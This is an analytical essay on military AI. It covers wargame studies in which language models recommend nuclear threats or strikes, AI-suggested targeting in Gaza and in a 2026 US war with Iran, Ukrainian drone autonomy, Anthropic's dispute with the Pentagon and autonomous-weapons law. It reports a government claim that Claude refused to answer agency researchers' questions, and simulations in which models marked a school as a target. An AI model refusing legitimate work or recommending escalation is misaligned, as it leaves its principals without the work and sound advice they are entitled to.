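The game's rules probably explain some of this. The side that escalates further on a turn gains territory in proportion to the difference, and enough territory wins the game. Every game had a winner, even those that reached all-out nuclear war, which a real leader could hardly call a win. Payne also cast one side's leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios told the models that an opportunity might not come again. The differences between models persisted when they swapped sides, so the roles do not explain everything. But 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely.

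Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, instead wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one of a few fixed options. They varied the wording and the country being advised, and ran each prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of escalation answers. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

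GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the contrast. Part of it comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns, independently each time, it would use them in about 27% of such games. GPT-5.2 used them in 64%. The rest may come from the deadlines, the opponent and the scoring, which a single multiple-choice question lacks.

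Neither study shows what would happen in a real command. The models had no staff to question them, no allies to consult and no sensors to check, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same scenarios, so they can't say whether the models are more aggressive than experts. In an earlier US–China wargame without nuclear options, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. A military would also give a model its own instructions and documents, which might make the model more or less aggressive.

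The more relevant risk is that a model influences a leader through its advice. The benchmark's most useful finding on this risk is that the models' advice was often inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The average rate of nuclear recommendations was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some such differences may reflect real doctrine. A staff officer who asked a model once would see a single confident recommendation, with no sign that a second run might have recommended a non-nuclear option.

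## AI-suggested targets with a person signing off

Officers planning conventional air strikes already use AI software that proposes people or buildings to attack, and they approve or reject each target. This should be an easier case than air defence, because the software can't fire and an attack on a building can usually wait. But officers in Gaza reportedly spent seconds on each target, and in the US war with Iran in 2026, staff did in minutes work that used to take hours. It is doubtful whether officers who approve targets that quickly are really making decisions.

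### From intelligence to a target list

A target-suggestion system starts with intelligence such as satellite photographs, drone video, intercepted calls and old reports. The software links records that seem to concern the same person or place, then searches them for features that analysts associate with an enemy force. It ranks the candidates and shows the highest-ranked ones to an officer. She should check that each target is military, estimate the harm to civilians, and then either reject the target or pass it on for approval.

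Errors can enter before the person signing off sees a suggested target. The software might link a phone to its previous owner, or rank a building highly because of a ten-year-old report. If the screen shows only a name, a location and a score, she cannot detect either error.

Under the laws of war, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, do what is feasible to verify a target, and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm for the military advantage expected. These duties fall on people, so the law treats the software's output as advice and the commander's approval as the decision. The campaign group Human Rights Watch argues in *Gaza* that no targeting decision should rest solely on a machine's recommendation. It adds that forces violate the laws of war if they act on such recommendations without sufficient scrutiny and harm civilians as a result. But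 "sufficient" does not specify a review time, so a signed form may not show whether the officer glanced at the target or studied it for an hour.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the reporting, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched in its data, which included some civil defence workers. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names.

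According to the officers, the army knew that the system was right about only 90% of the people it identified as militants. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure he was male. The army did not require them to find out why the machine had chosen each target or to look at the raw intelligence.

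If 10% of the people on a list of 37,000 were there by mistake, that is 3,700 people. The 10% can only refer to people on the list, because more than two million people lived in Gaza, and a system that wrongly marked a tenth of everyone it scored would have produced over 200,000 names. Confirming that a target is male would catch very few of the mistakes on the list, because a male civil defence worker, for example, would pass the check.

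The Israel Defense Forces dispute the central claims. The table sets their reply to the Guardian beside the officers' account.

| Point | Officers quoted by Abraham | Reply from the IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | An AI system that scores people | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| People marked | Up to 37,000 | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
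| Accuracy | About 90% | No figure |
| Review | About 20 seconds, mostly to check sex | An independent examination of each target, with no time given |
| Civilian harm | A permissive policy | An individual assessment for each target |

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also compares the two accounts. The IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did, so their accounts of review could both be true if practice was laxer than the directives. But the IDF also denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, which contradicts the officers' description.

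Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully do so unless the IDF opens its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding makes careful review more important but does not show how long the reviews took.

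### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main targeting software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The system combines satellite images and other intelligence for planners. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how they plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

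Officials have confirmed the general use of AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information but that people decided what to attack and when.

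The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is known only from press reports, which differ. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts could describe the same work, since a point of interest becomes a target once someone decides to strike it.

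US forces also struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This figure and the number of targets Claude suggested come from different reports, and the lists may not have been the same, so the figures don't show that officers approved nearly all of its suggestions. To know whether the approvals were a formality, we would need the number of suggestions officers rejected.

### The school in Minab

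Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

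The Pentagon began a full investigation in March, and most of what is known about its findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had been visible in satellite images for years. According to The New Indian Express, an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

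The investigators named overreliance on AI as one cause of the strike, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

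Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or any flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Staff were therefore relying on the software for a check that Palantir considered the military's job. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

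Other accounts put more of the blame on people. Semafor's sources said in March that humans were at fault, not AI. CNN's sources, cited by The New Arab, said the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and staff ignored them for "expediency". This fits poorly with Bloomberg's account of staff who trusted the software to warn them, unless the alerts appeared in a different program or appeared so often that people stopped reading them.

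None of these accounts shows that an AI system chose the school. The best-supported explanation is that people failed to update a record, and that a faster process left less chance of catching the mistake. AI made that pace possible and, if Bloomberg's sources are right, gave staff false confidence that the record had been checked. In later simulations by the testing company Vals, several AI models marked the school as a target on recent satellite photographs, Claude most often. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* notes that the tests don't establish any role in the strike.

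A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House dismissed its report. The mission's finding concerns the United States, and the laws of war apply in the same way whether the faulty record reached the commander through Maven or on paper.

### The arithmetic of review

The time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes each works, divided by the number of targets. The table applies this to the 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours, using assumed numbers of reviewers.

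| Reviewers working one eight-hour shift | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 24 |
| 125 | 60 |

If a proper review takes an hour, which is also an assumption, 1,000 targets need 125 eight-hour shifts. That is little staff time for a force that can hit 1,000 targets in a day. The reviews could also be done before the day of the strikes. Unlike a Patriot crew, which cannot choose when a missile arrives, the United States chose when to attack, and the buildings on its list were not going to move. Ten reviewers who started five working days before the strikes would have had 24 minutes for each target.

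The same calculation for Lavender gives a starker contrast. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about 26 shifts. At half an hour each, the work would take 18,500 hours, or a little over nine weeks for fifty officers. If nine weeks was too long to wait, the army could have started with the most important names. The officers told Abraham that most of the people on the list were of low importance.

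The case for a quick decision is much stronger when the target is something like a mobile missile launcher, which may drive away within minutes. A commander can reserve fast approval for such targets and have staff review fixed ones beforehand.

If there is too little time to review every target, checking a random sample can help show whether the list is sound. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. A random sample of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If 50 are wrong, the chance is over 99%. If a careful check of the sample finds an error, the commander could stop and have staff check the rest. Sampling can't be relied on to catch a particular mistake, such as a school listed as a target, but it can reveal that the database is out of date before anyone fires.

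More time to review the target would not necessarily have saved the school in Minab. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite images with new ones. A brief look at a recent photograph and the analyst's note would have been more useful than an hour spent studying the old record.

### Ukraine's move towards autonomy

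Ukraine's army has fewer people to spare, and it can't choose when the fighting starts. Another opinion essay in The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that examines video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. People still validate the targets and decide which ones to use scarce ammunition on. Officials say the system filters information for these people but doesn't replace their judgement.

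If each detection needs five minutes of an analyst's time, 12,000 detections a week take 1,000 hours, or 25 analysts working 40 hours each. Ukraine could probably find 25 analysts, but finding a skilled pilot for every drone would be much harder. An attack drone can cost as little as $400, and at that price the $2.8 billion Ukraine set aside for them in 2025 would buy seven million. Frontline units have only 50–60% of the soldiers they are supposed to have.

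Drone operators are also targets. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in a week. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, says Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". He first wants to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants the drones to be fully autonomous.

Only full autonomy delegates decisions to AI. In late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations. The danger to operators is a strong reason to move them away from the front, but not by itself a reason to let a machine choose whom to attack.

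A remotely flown drone depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam as the drone approaches its target. If the drone can guide itself for the last stretch, it can still hit the vehicle that the operator picked. According to the essay, most systems currently use autonomy for this, for navigating through jamming and for avoiding collisions. The operator still chooses the target, but she can't call off the strike if a civilian car pulls up beside the vehicle after the link fails.

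This can easily lead to delegation. If a jammed drone loses sight of its target, engineers could program it to return home, crash in an empty field or look for a similar target. With the last option, the operator approves a kind of target in a certain area, and the drone selects the specific one. Each software change may seem minor, and the army can move from advice to delegation without anyone announcing it.

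Ukraine has already delegated some defensive decisions. Its Octopus interceptor finds and destroys Russian drones in the air without a person approving each interception. The essay defends this with the same argument it uses for automatic fire against a missile raid, and a mistake usually does less harm here because a drone has no crew. The argument doesn't apply to a system that attacks people on the ground, where a wrong identification may kill a civilian.

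The essay recommends that armed forces state, for each type of mission, what role people have in the decision loop and what the forces give up by choosing that arrangement. For slow, high-stakes decisions, they should keep requiring a person to approve each one. The officials give good reasons why Ukraine wants autonomy, but judging whether the trade-off is worthwhile would also require the error rates of systems such as Avengers and Octopus under jamming.

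### Who sets the limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A military that buys AI from a company may have to accept the company's conditions. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American companies. It later sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic says it requested two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons, because it considers today's models too unreliable, and mass domestic surveillance, which it regards as a violation of Americans' fundamental rights.

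The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude its products from military contracts. The military reportedly kept using Claude in the war.

Anthropic's exceptions, as the company describes them, would not have prevented Claude from suggesting targets for an officer to approve. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes the company's terms as much stricter. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said they rule out battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the terms could have restricted a system like Maven.

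The government argues that a state answers for its wars, so its own leaders should decide how to fight them. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) develops this argument. A supplier with no formal authority over an army can still restrict what the army does by training a model to refuse certain tasks, changing it in an update or withdrawing it. The paper proposes that the state keep control of the limits, the logs and the final approval, and be able to replace one company's model with another's. The paper is conceptual and tests none of these claims, and its proposal supports having several suppliers more than it supports blacklisting one.

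Anthropic argues that a company knows its product's weaknesses and should be free to refuse uses it considers unsafe. Seventeen former national security officials support its challenge in a court filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argue that developers will stop building safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes. They also object that Hegseth announced the designation four days before issuing the formal determination.

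However, a supplier's limits cover only its own product. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Even if Anthropic is right about autonomous weapons, its refusal does little good when a competitor accepts the work. Voters who dislike a company's limits also cannot remove its managers.

Congress could set limits that apply to every supplier and that the public can read. The Pentagon's demand for contracts that allow "all lawful uses" makes legislation more important, because such contracts are only as restrictive as the law. Legislators are too slow to judge whether each new model is reliable enough for a task, but they could decide which uses need evidence of reliability and who must examine it, and leave the testing to specialists.

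The courts have so far reached different results on two designations. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which was made under a different statute, by two votes to one.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and the government feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The majority held that the statute doesn't require hostile intent by the supplier, but the dissenting judge disagreed. Herbert Smith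 Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the designation was still in force two days later. The rulings concern what the Pentagon may refuse to buy, so they don't settle what an AI system may do in war or how carefully an officer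 must check its suggestions.

### What the reviewer and the investigator need to see

An officer reviewing a suggested target first needs to see its sources and their dates. For a building, the screen could show the photograph used for the original classification next to the most recent one, and any analyst's note about the site. In Minab, this would probably have been the most useful safeguard, but it would have required the military to connect its databases.

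Stated confidence can help if it refers to a specific claim. A system may report 98% confidence that a building matches the one in the database but have no information about whether it is still a barracks. If the system combines the two into one score, the officer may mistake confidence about the location for confidence about the use. The scores also have to be calibrated, so that about nine in ten targets rated at 90% are correct. This is hard to check in a war because an army may never learn who was in a building it destroyed.

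The person signing off also needs enough time to review each target. Her commander can give her that time by limiting how many targets one person may approve in a shift. If each review takes an hour, the limit for an eight-hour shift would be eight.

Logs are useful mainly to investigators. Wei and Shu want them to record the model and its version, the prompts, the rules that applied, any human intervention and the outcome. The logs should also show how long each officer had a target open and how many she rejected. If an officer rejects none of 500 suggestions, they may all have been sound, or she may have stopped checking them. Supervisors could test this by adding a few targets they know to be wrong, as long as the exercise can't lead to a strike.

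An enemy who learned which features the software looks for could hide them, or imitate them at a civilian site to provoke an attack. Detailed records can therefore go only to people with security clearance, such as the officer, military investigators and some members of a parliament. The family of someone killed by mistake is unlikely to see the records. The public could safely receive totals, such as the number of suggestions, the share that officers rejected and the typical review time. Those totals would resolve much of the dispute about Lavender.

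Even legislators with security clearances may have to wait to see a report. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that Pentagon officials planned to withhold the Minab report until after the November elections at the earliest. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete. According to the newspaper, officials said this one had been nearly finished for several months, yet a Pentagon official who answered its questions said it was still going on.

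## Rules for autonomous weapons in Washington, London and Geneva

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after someone activates it. The Patriot air-defence system does this in automatic mode, and some drones in Ukraine do so when jamming cuts off their operators. A government that restricts such weapons may put its own forces at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. The United States has nevertheless had written rules since 2012, and in November 2026 the members of a UN weapons convention agreed to spend two years developing international ones. But a defence secretary can rewrite the American rules, and the UN talks may end without a treaty.

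### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once activated. The definition includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual targets or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model, because a model is too broad to count as a specific group.

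A weapon's classification depends partly on what its users intend. A missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that its seeker will detect only the chosen target. Those tactics can fail. In 2003, a Patriot interceptor searching for a ballistic missile homed in on an F/A-18 instead. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants the definitions updated because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

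The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a human in the loop. Officials reviewing a weapon look for human judgement both in the military's plans for using it and in how operators will use it. A commander could satisfy the rule by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

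Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, that its design accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

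The rules exempt defence against attacks that leave too little time to approve each shot. The exemption applies if an operator can stop the weapon, the weapon attacks equipment rather than people, and it protects a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle or ship from "time-critical or saturation attacks". A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to some typical cases.

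| Weapon | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a vehicle its operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that attacks any tank of one model in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Supervised battery that fires automatically at missiles attacking a staffed base | Autonomous | No |
| Supervised gun that fires automatically at people approaching a base | Autonomous | Yes |
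| Software that defends a computer network | Outside the directive | No |

The exemption makes sense where approving each shot would let missiles through. But it depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, which may differ from what the weapon hits. In 2003, Patriot was assigned to intercept missiles, so it would probably have qualified, yet it killed three airmen. The exemption also means that senior officials don't ask about risks to people who are not targets, which was the most important question to ask about Patriot.

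Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. Testers must use realistic conditions and an adversary who adapts. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or request instructions from an operator. The military must monitor the weapon after fielding it and test it again if the software or the surroundings change enough. These duties would have addressed several of Patriot's faults. However, the directive sets no maximum error rate. It refers to "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks and lets officials set the thresholds.

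The Pentagon's directive also requires that relevant personnel be able to understand, audit and explain a weapon's technology and data sources. The public gets much less information. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about specific weapons, the Pentagon would not discuss their reviews, so outsiders can hardly tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons.

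KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The auditors asked officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. But the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

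### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also requires a yearly review to keep up with AI's capabilities. It isn't clear whether Hegseth has issued the update, so parts of the 2023 text may no longer apply.

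CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the new definition to cover the whole chain of software that links sensors to weapons. This would fill a gap. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover separate software that suggests targets, such as Maven, however much that software influences what the military attacks.

The administration's other decisions suggest that it wants looser rules. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. According to the doctrine, systems in which a human initiates actions (in the loop) will give way to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop), and the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine calls for unambiguous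 ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so the reply doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine's account of the future.

Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

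He has also shortened the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and that the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, the same trade-off as in the earlier comparison. These rules are reasonable for defence against drones, as long as reviewers can still refuse requests. But an official who must explain refusals but not approvals has a reason to approve doubtful requests.

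Senator Ruben Gallego worries that a fast rewrite could endanger American forces. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger to American and allied personnel if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. He also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, and whether adversaries might deliberately cause accidents with autonomous weapons so that allies withdraw permission for American bases. These risks give a country reasons to want reliable weapons whatever its rivals do.

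Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, is also cautious. He can imagine AI determining targets in future, but said people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could put some of these rules into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer change them alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets more specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a weapon, it must have fail-safes that allow manual control, and it must keep records of the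 data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also make the directive's review process law.

Another provision would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might be the most useful part of the bill. Patriot crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, 12 years before the fatal errors, and a shared record would make it harder to ignore such warnings.

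The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technologies and supports a command for robotic systems. It would prohibit autonomous systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. Liang also points out that the bill relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose funding the department's budget request would cut by two-thirds.

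The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is much less detailed. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave the specifics to the department. Congress had not settled the matter by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to add strong safeguards to the bill. If the House version prevails, the Pentagon will both write the limits and decide whether it has met them.

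### Britain's debate about choosing targets

British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that people always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries are debating similar changes.

The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement was already less strict than that requirement. It called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and allowed people to exercise control by setting a system's operating limits in advance. The officials may want to change a stricter internal rule, or to use freedom that the 2022 wording already gave them.

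The official's argument rests on the same premise about rivals as the general case for delegation, and it has the same limits. The government could relax the rule for jammed drones or incoming missiles, where waiting for approval might mean losing a fight, and keep it for attacks on buildings that British forces have time to examine.

### The decision in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which countries adopted in 1980 to limit weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has protocols for different weapons, including mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new protocol.

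An expert group spent three years working on possible elements of an agreement about autonomous weapons and finished on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group's text describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that can't comply. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes. The final version no longer mentions ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

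The Pentagon's own directive requires several of these qualities. Its principles call for reliable and traceable AI, and relevant personnel must be able to explain the technology. The United States could therefore probably accept much of the deleted language in practice. It may be objecting to an international obligation that it could not change or waive alone.

By September, 70 parties to the convention (55%) supported negotiations on binding rules, which would have been enough under majority voting. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument before the convention's Review Conference of 16–21 November. Citing Reuters, it adds that about 100 countries supported establishing binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia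 and Israel were among those opposed.

The conference instead gave the experts two more years. Anews reports that they are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the option of a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

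Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, expects the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The mandate therefore leaves open what the rules will contain and whether they will form a binding treaty or a voluntary code. Any party can still block the outcome in 2028, so the talks could produce neither.

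### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has offered the clearest outline for a treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others. The committee considers a weapon too unpredictable if its users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to write into a text that no longer mentions predictability or explainability.

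The International Committee of the Red Cross's position, first published in 2021, would restrict the autonomous weapons it would not ban. They could attack only objects that are military by nature. States would limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many attacks it makes, and would use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. People would have to supervise it and be able to switch it off in time.

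The limit on area can greatly reduce errors. Suppose a drone is looking for a military lorry in a region with one similar civilian lorry per square kilometre, and it mistakes 1% of the civilian lorries it sees for its target. The chance of at least one mistake is about 63% if it searches 100 square kilometres, but about 4% if it searches four. This reduction doesn't require the drone to get better at recognising lorries, but the drone must be able to tell where it is.

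A system that intercepts missiles attacks objects, so the ban on targeting people would not cover it. It would remain legal if its behaviour was predictable and its users obeyed the restrictions. A warship in open sea could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a battery near an airport would have more difficulty meeting them because civilian aircraft may be within range. The battery's users might have to close the airspace or confine automatic fire to parts of it.

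Both the Red Cross proposal and the Pentagon's exemption allow supervised defence against incoming missiles, which is the strongest case for delegation. The Red Cross would ban weapons that target people outright, while the Pentagon would let senior officials approve them. States could write an explicit exception for missile defence into a treaty and still keep the ban on weapons that target people.

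### Existing law

Opponents of a treaty can argue that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, which is true but not a complete answer. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the duties to protect civilians apply to these weapons as to any others. On this view, a commander is responsible for the weapon he launches, whether a person or a machine picks the target.

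Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) replies in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that criminal law usually requires intent, which is hard to show when nobody chose the particular victims. In July 2026, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

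That case is less clear-cut than he suggests. A drone can fly into a building whether or not it chooses its own targets, and an attacker has to consider civilians near a petrol station with any weapon. But the general reply is sound, because existing law requires precautions without specifying how predictable a weapon must be or how long it may search for targets on its own. A treaty could set such limits, and a commander who broke them could be at fault even without intending the deaths.

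### Rivals and the ban on landmines

The British official's argument that rules restrain only the states that obey them is also the most common objection to a treaty. The closest precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A mine is in effect a very simple autonomous weapon, since a person lays it and the victim's footstep sets it off. In 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to restrict mines. Canada and other supporters of a ban then negotiated the 1997 treaty separately.

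More than 160 countries have joined the Mine Ban Treaty and together destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, though the United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined. The treaty shows that a ban can change what many armies do even when the strongest ones stay out.

The mine ban treaty also supports the objection. In 2025, after years of membership, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave because they felt threatened and wanted mines available against Russia, which the treaty did not bind. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably sooner, because armies are already using such weapons against each other.

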